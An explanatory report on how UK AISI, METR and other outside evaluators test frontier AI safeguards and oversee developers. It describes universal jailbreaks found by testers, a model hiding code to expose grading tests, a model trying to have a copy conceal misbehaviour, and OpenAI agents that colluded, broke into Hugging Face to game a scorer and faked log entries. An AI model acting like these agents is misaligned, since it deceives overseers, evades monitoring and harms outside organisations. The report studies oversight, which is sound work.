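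OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing beyond UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards, so part of the overall improvement would have happened without UK AISI. Fixes made in response to specific UK AISI reports are easier to credit to the institute.

### A redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic asked both institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that detects and blocks attempted jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers could start with an unprotected model and work up to the fully protected one. They had documents on the safeguards' design and on weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and they could see the classifiers' score for each attempt. During critical phases the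 teams were in touch every day.

The testers found a range of weaknesses, and several of their attacks were universal. Anthropic mostly responded with routine repairs, patching some weaknesses and improving detection for others. But after the testers developed a particularly sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than just block that attack.

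This is the best-documented case of a government finding that changed a design. Unlike a patch, a redesign can also stop untried variants of an attack, if the developer has understood what the attacks have in common. Anthropic does not say when the testers made the finding, how long the redesign took, or how the new structure fared against them. They probably did attack it, since Anthropic kept giving them its latest systems. At the time of the post, they had just produced another effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards.

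In February 2026, five months later, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so even the industry's strongest safeguards could still be broken after Anthropic's redesign.

### GPT-5.5 and the check that failed

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. UK AISI had tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and how well its safeguards kept people from using it for them.

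UK AISI had two versions of GPT-5.5, one representative of the version OpenAI planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level short hacking tasks when given five tries at each. GPT-5.4 had solved 71.4%, though the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The simulation left out many features of real networks, including defensive tools, so UK AISI limited its conclusion to small, poorly protected networks that an attacker had already entered.

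OpenAI meant to keep such cyber abilities from the general public while giving vetted security professionals fuller access. It trained the model to refuse, ran a monitor that blocked dangerous answers, and reviewed suspicious accounts. UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It got the model to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long, multi-step tasks.

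OpenAI reports that it then made several updates to the safeguards. But the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, and the testers could not verify before the model's release whether the final set-up worked.

OpenAI also offered evidence from outside experts it had hired to attack the cyber safeguards. The final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That assurance covers only the attacks these experts found, which did not include UK AISI's. For UK AISI's attack, the card describes only the updates and the failed check, and does not state that the jailbreak had stopped working.

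Shakeel Hashim criticised the release that week in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Hashim praised companies for letting governments test their models, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim argued that testing has limited value if testers cannot verify such a claim and the company has no duty to listen to them, and that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing the same as OpenAI. Hashim also conceded that the updated safeguards might hold, and that monitoring and account bans give some further protection.

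Hashim's main point is right, and the article is more favourable to OpenAI on one detail than the system card warrants. The system card limits its assurance about blocked jailbreaks to certain campaigns. Transformer repeats the assurance without that limit, which makes it sound as if it also covered UK AISI's attack. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed both the six-hour jailbreak and the failed check in the system card, though a company that wanted UK AISI's name purely for show would have had good reason to omit them.

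UK AISI had developed the attack from nothing in six hours, so retrying it on a correctly configured version should have taken less time, though searching for variants would have taken longer. The card gives no dates for the attack, the updates or the failed check, so an outsider cannot tell whether delaying the release by a day would have been enough for a retest, or whether OpenAI considered doing so. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. By that rule, UK AISI's result lapsed as soon as OpenAI changed the safeguards, so GPT-5.5 went on sale without a valid government finding on them.

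### Repeated rounds on GPT-5.6

The next model got more attention before its general release on 9 July. OpenAI said testing would continue during the limited preview the US government had requested.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which UK AISI attacked the model's safeguards and OpenAI repaired them. As in the biological work a year earlier, the testers could read the monitor's reasoning. They also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. In every round they found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some of these allowed long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it, without any apparent loss of skill by the model.

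In the card, OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported. It makes a stronger claim about four private testing organisations, saying that it had mitigated all of their findings. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, meaning it thought the underlying weakness remained.

The six hours of April and the "hours" of July don't show that the safeguards had failed to improve, because the July testers could see things that no real attacker would see, and the April card does not describe access of that kind. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones did. Experts who know how a safeguard was built can still defeat it, even if it stops far more ordinary attempts.

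OpenAI also added a new layer of defence to its two stronger models. It monitors a model's internal activity for patterns that suggest a harmful answer is coming, and can pause the answer while a second system checks it. OpenAI does not credit UK AISI with the layer, though its appearance within three months of UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests a response. OpenAI had also been searching for universal jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack from that search succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after further changes. The new layer may have resulted more from this search than from the government's findings.

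OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September provides better evidence of a lasting routine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company tests the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. OpenAI doesn't say who found them, but if they include UK AISI's attacks, the institute's findings now help to protect later models. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques for this, so it is again hard to tell what the government testers contributed.

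### How UK AISI gets access and what it publishes

UK AISI works with developers by voluntary agreement, and each developer decides how much to show it. The institute says the work is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

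Government testers sometimes continue to have access after the first test. After UK AISI published its results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version. That version did better and was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, so the published results understated what the model could do by then.

UK AISI publishes capability tests of named models, research on testing methods, and free software for other testers, but the public mostly depends on companies for information about repairs to their safeguards. The institute is willing to publish results that a developer won't like, which suggests that it does more than lend its name to developers. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, it reported that in simulations the model made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI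 models had. OpenAI had described the model as better at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI and OpenAI used different tests, so both may be right.

UK AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents it was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. UK AISI investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way and changed its own security. Developers who hand over models without safeguards have to trust the tester to contain them, and an incident like this could make them more reluctant to share such models.

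### Whether more money would help

UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press, to fund testing as well as its work on alignment, fraud, persuasion and many other areas. The testing load is growing. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within four and a half months, and GPT-5.6 took several rounds of testing.

OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost roughly $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If UK AISI did the same for three releases a year from each of five developers, it would cost about $21 million (15 × $1.4 million), or about a quarter of its budget, not counting staff to study the results. It could afford this for a few models, but not for all of them without giving up other work.

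UK AISI's testers took six hours to find the jailbreak in GPT-5.5. To confirm the repair, they needed a correctly configured version and time before the launch, and only OpenAI could give them these. A larger budget would not have solved this problem, because it would let the institute test more models but would not entitle it to retest any of them.

### How far the developers' accounts can be trusted

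It is fairly safe to conclude that government testing has led to fixes. The testers found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed or not yet dealt with, and the companies changed their products in response, including the design in one case. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave much deeper access than a favourable announcement would have required. The arrangements therefore seem to be more than ceremonial, at least at these two companies.

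It is much less certain that the fixes worked. None of the accounts includes a dated retest by the testers of the version customers received. The biological work comes closest, because UK AISI kept attacking as OpenAI made repairs, but there too the assessment of whether they worked is OpenAI's. This gap is serious for safeguards because the testers' repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that blocking one jailbreak often leaves similar ones open.

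The accounts may also be a biased sample. Suppose testers report ten weaknesses and a developer fixes five. If the developer describes only four of the fixes, every weakness readers see will have been fixed, though the true rate is half. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves what private evaluators publish, to protect confidential information and check accuracy, so it could select their findings in this way. The post lists OpenAI's work with CAISI and UK AISI separately, so these terms may not apply to government testers. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards include some awkward results, but readers can't tell from them how many OpenAI left out.

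OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two developers to sign US testing agreements, made all of these repairs. There may be a selection effect, so the same testing could change less at Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

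## Private evaluators testing models before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers let private organisations test their models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit founded in 2022 by Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR studies what models can do without human direction, such as completing long software projects, doing AI research and acquiring resources, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Apollo Research looks for *scheming*, in which a model deceives people to pursue aims they did not give it. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology. None of these organisations has official standing, so they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

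### From contract to publication

Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start work. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released give the company approval over publications and limit evaluators to non-commercial uses of their results. An unreleased model's outputs are confidential, as is anything an evaluator discovers by using the model. The contract's terms are also confidential, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about them.

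Next, the developer gives the evaluator access to the model, usually through an interface that takes prompts and returns answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final version and a "railfree" one, which presumably lacked the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A year earlier, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had caught many cases of cheating and helped to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

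The evaluator also needs information about the model. OpenAI gave METR a guide to Codex, the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, along with updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. An evaluator often cannot verify such answers.

The time evaluators get with a model before release varies widely. METR had four weeks with GPT-5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed. Over a longer period, the developer may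 change the model so much that the results no longer apply.

Finally, the evaluator writes up its results and the developer reviews the draft. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published it on 26 June, the day OpenAI launched the model to selected partners and about two weeks before its general release.

### What METR could conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol

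METR's main measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how one treats such attempts:

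- as failures, METR's usual rule: 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours);
- discarded: 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours);
- as successes: more than 270 hours.

The top of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied. METR's conclusion does not fully support OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI rated the model below "High", a lower threshold than "Critical".

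OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these. But it warned that a later model that seemed to behave better might only have learned to avoid detection, and that testing before release could not settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems. The evaluation gave customers a second opinion before general release, but METR's post mentions no change that OpenAI made as a result.

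### Reviewing methods and asking specialists

OpenAI calls METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol "independent evaluation," in which outsiders apply their own methods. OpenAI also uses methodology review, in which outsiders examine its experiments, and expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field.

A methodology review produced the clearest change. Before releasing its open models, gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make them through further training. It ran the test itself because few outsiders have the necessary computing infrastructure, and it showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI then changed the test's training procedure in response to their recommendations. It published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own account.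 This is good evidence that outsiders improved a safety test. OpenAI does not say whether the improved test changed its estimate of the danger or its plans for the release.

To test ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave specialists a version that would answer any request and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own. The specialists rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Specialists can tell a useful laboratory instruction from a vague summary, but their ratings for novices are predictions, not measurements of what novices manage to do.

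### How much an evaluation can support

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access to models into three levels. With *black-box* access, evaluators can send prompts, read the outputs and sometimes the chain of thought, and get basic information about the model. This is enough to find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance. With *grey-box* access, they can also train the model further on their own data, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and see how the safety filters respond. They can then estimate more reliably what the model could do if someone misused it. With *white-box* access, they can also examine the model's internal activity, and the developer shares detailed records of its training data and its own tests. This probably allows the most accurate judgement of risk, because evaluators can look for abilities and behaviour that prompting alone would miss.

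Under this scheme, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR could read the model's reasoning and use a version without guardrails. UK AISI's access to the same model was closer to grey-box, because its testers could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The first level assumes 20 business days, so a one-week evaluation falls short of it. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer the second level now. The main risk is that an evaluator could use the probabilities to work out trade secrets such as a model's size, but they argue that contracts and technical controls would probably contain this risk.

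Brundage and colleagues ask instead how far a reader can rely on the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits:

| Level | Basis for the audit | Example of a conclusion it supports | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months on one system, with some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
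| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous access, with authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
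| AAL-4, very high | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper rates the best practice of late 2025 at AAL-1, and gives METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report and the gpt-oss review as early examples. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the modest rating is unlikely to reflect hostility to its work. At this level, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value, so they can report that they found nothing alarming but can't rule out that the company left something out. The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A leading developer could easily pay for either, so reluctance to open its records is probably the larger obstacle.

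### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a *risk report*, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR checks the argument and says where it disagrees. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and came out in October 2025 with METR's review and an internal review.

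Anthropic sent METR an unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR asked about more than two dozen points. METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revision led METR to drop two criticisms it had rated significant and six it had rated minor. One of the significant criticisms was that Anthropic had traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, although they could also arise at other stages. The other was that Anthropic should state more clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

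These changes were to a document, and there is weaker evidence that METR's questions led to new tests. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power, and METR questioned how well Anthropic had explained the results. Anthropic then told METR about further scans and a basic human check of the 4% of tasks the scan had failed to cover. METR reduced its criticism from significant to minor but does not say whether Anthropic did any of this work because of the review.

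METR also thought that Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios as tests. It recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its Claude Code use instead of 10%. If that 10% is a random sample, a single session in which the model misbehaves has a 90% chance of going unmonitored. The review records no response to either point and no change to safeguards.

METR's second review of 2026 covered the risk that a model could automate AI research. Anthropic had ruled this out mainly by surveying 16 of its staff. It reported that none thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially answered otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from Anthropic's private answers that one of the five had never directly changed that answer. METR's *Review of "Risks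 from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) therefore called the published summary inaccurate. METR removed the criticism from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR's other objections to the survey stood. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish a 1% risk from a 49% one. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating research. The second reason is sound for a model already on sale, but it cannot inform a decision about whether to release one.

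The reviews of Anthropic's next report also came late. Anthropic published that report in August and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that estimate in October, using only the report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had far more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because this finding came 16 weeks after that date, it was of limited use to anyone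 deciding what to do about those models.

### One report on four companies

Early in 2026, METR tried assessing companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and gave it private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies chose which private facts it could disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not yet make one very hard to shut down.

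The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's usual terms. But until they approved private information for publication, they could leave the project without any public announcement. Four stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth left after seeing an unfavourable draft. METR also let companies remove or anonymise private details, and disclosed these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

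### Whether an evaluator has stopped a release

There is no well-documented case of a private evaluator keeping a finished model off the market. The closest case is probably Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found that an early version schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic continued training the model and released a later version. Apollo's advice concerned an unfinished model, so it is hard to say whether the advice delayed the release.

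In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of METR's published evaluations. The list omits both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, so it is weak evidence about who tested the shelved model.

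OpenAI's published contract terms are another reason not to read too much into the silence. Under those terms, results from a model that never reaches the public stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release them, so an evaluator whose findings had stopped a release couldn't say so without OpenAI's permission. But OpenAI could have made the decision look more independent by crediting an outside evaluator, and it reportedly did not. On balance, OpenAI seems to have acted on its own tests.

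The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is a better candidate for a case in which outsiders delayed a release, but the US government requested the preview. Private evaluators only gained time from it, since OpenAI worked with expert organisations on its safeguards before the general release.

### Payment, access and confidentiality

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out paying for favorable results, but assessors may still hope to be hired again. Researchers have run experiments in other industries on how auditors are affected by who pays them.

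METR refuses payment for its evaluations, although it accepts access and free use of models from developers. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little need of fees. But it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. METR says that its need for good working relationships influenced the four-company report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It stands by the report's conclusions. A careful evaluator might well cut such claims anyway, but METR would presumably have felt less pressure to do so if companies could not withdraw.

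Developers also have some reason to stay on good terms with evaluators, since few organisations can do this work. Business Standard reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite its funding. A developer that shut METR out might struggle to find an equally reputable replacement.

Confidentiality terms give developers more direct control. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on private information. METR replied that both sides informally understood that the review would check only for secrets, and that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic likewise had the right to veto METR's reviews of its 2026 risk reports up to October. After Anthropic's feedback, METR reworded one minor criticism in March. That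 spring it also published its original criticisms alongside the updated versions and recommended that readers use the originals. In October, again after feedback, it clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology without changing any conclusion. METR's account is fairly persuasive about the published reviews, several of which criticise Anthropic sharply, but it can't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a release.

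METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had better terms in one respect. Anthropic could remove private information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. But by METR's account, much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

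## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who tests a model remotely cannot see how closely the developer monitors the AI agents it uses in its own research, or which systems those agents can access. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators examine this from the inside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. It usually takes place in the developer's offices.

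METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers spent three weeks in March examining Anthropic's internal monitoring, the first evaluation of this kind. According to METR, the researcher found weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, found one another while doing so, and attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the scorer worked.

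OpenAI let two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They presented their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

OpenAI chose the period the evaluators would study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training.

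The choice of dates also limited what the investigators studied. They covered the attack on another company, but very little of what came before it and nothing that came after. OpenAI had said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

The investigators could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. At first they got about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they noted the limits of this set in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back twice,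 extending a planned two-day visit to six days. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant traffic.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Many were also interested in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

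OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on this work. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits the outsiders with revealing more about the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. OpenAI supplied all the data, so the outsiders contributed their own analysis and a check on completeness rather than a second source of evidence. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, which made their analysis less independent. METR found that the model made errors and could not rule out that it had lied.

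### The terms of the investigation

METR took no money but used free model access worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. METR wrote that it had disclosed every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

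METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. It stood by its conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this kind of pressure.

Charnock and colleagues object that the investigators had too little access and too few people for an incident of this size. That is fair, though OpenAI did respond when the investigators asked for more. It seems a more serious fault that the investigators, who described in great detail what had gone wrong, had no mandate to check whether OpenAI had fixed it.

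### A second team at OpenAI

During the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, another team of one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and their company-issued devices stayed in the building.

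The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary became public in October. Under the terms of the agreement, the evaluators couldn't say what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

As with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, no outsider confirmed the repair. The reason here is very unlikely to have been that outsiders could not be given access, since the evaluators had already been inside the system, but they would have had to return to check the repair.

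### Two pledges on one day

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, to which he said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing". He argued that outsiders need such access to verify that developers follow the safety practices they describe. The same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea but did not commit to it.

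The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. In October Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers should allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on their access.

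### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Six METR employees got desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Architecture is excluded because METR's evaluators may also work with other developers, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason.

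METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. The embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic cannot see its work.

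These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones, under which Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of the company's risk reports. The timing suggests that METR's bargaining contributed to the change, although Anthropic had also made a public promise that it would have been embarrassed to break. The new terms change what outsiders may see and publish, but there is no evidence yet on whether they change Anthropic's safety work.

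METR's position is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
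- The third adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

Anthropic decides who belongs in which tier. It says it will consider promoting SecureBio after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to do good work and perhaps also to be agreeable.

Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting company Accenture, whose other business with Anthropic has led to a dispute over whether Faculty is independent enough. Anthropic says it requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet those requirements as written, since it is too large to depend on one client. But it still has commercial reasons to avoid upsetting Anthropic that METR, which refuses fees, does not have. Reuters also reported a broader concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.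 Even an evaluator with no financial interest would therefore depend on the company for its role.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation. Both said OpenAI had linked their dismissals to their dealings with evaluators.

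Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, orally and without details, was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for her work and the IT department had never removed that access.

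OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, in a story republished by KJZZ, that they had done so more than once and not only in work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust that the three had not mentioned in their public letter. The leaders also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment.

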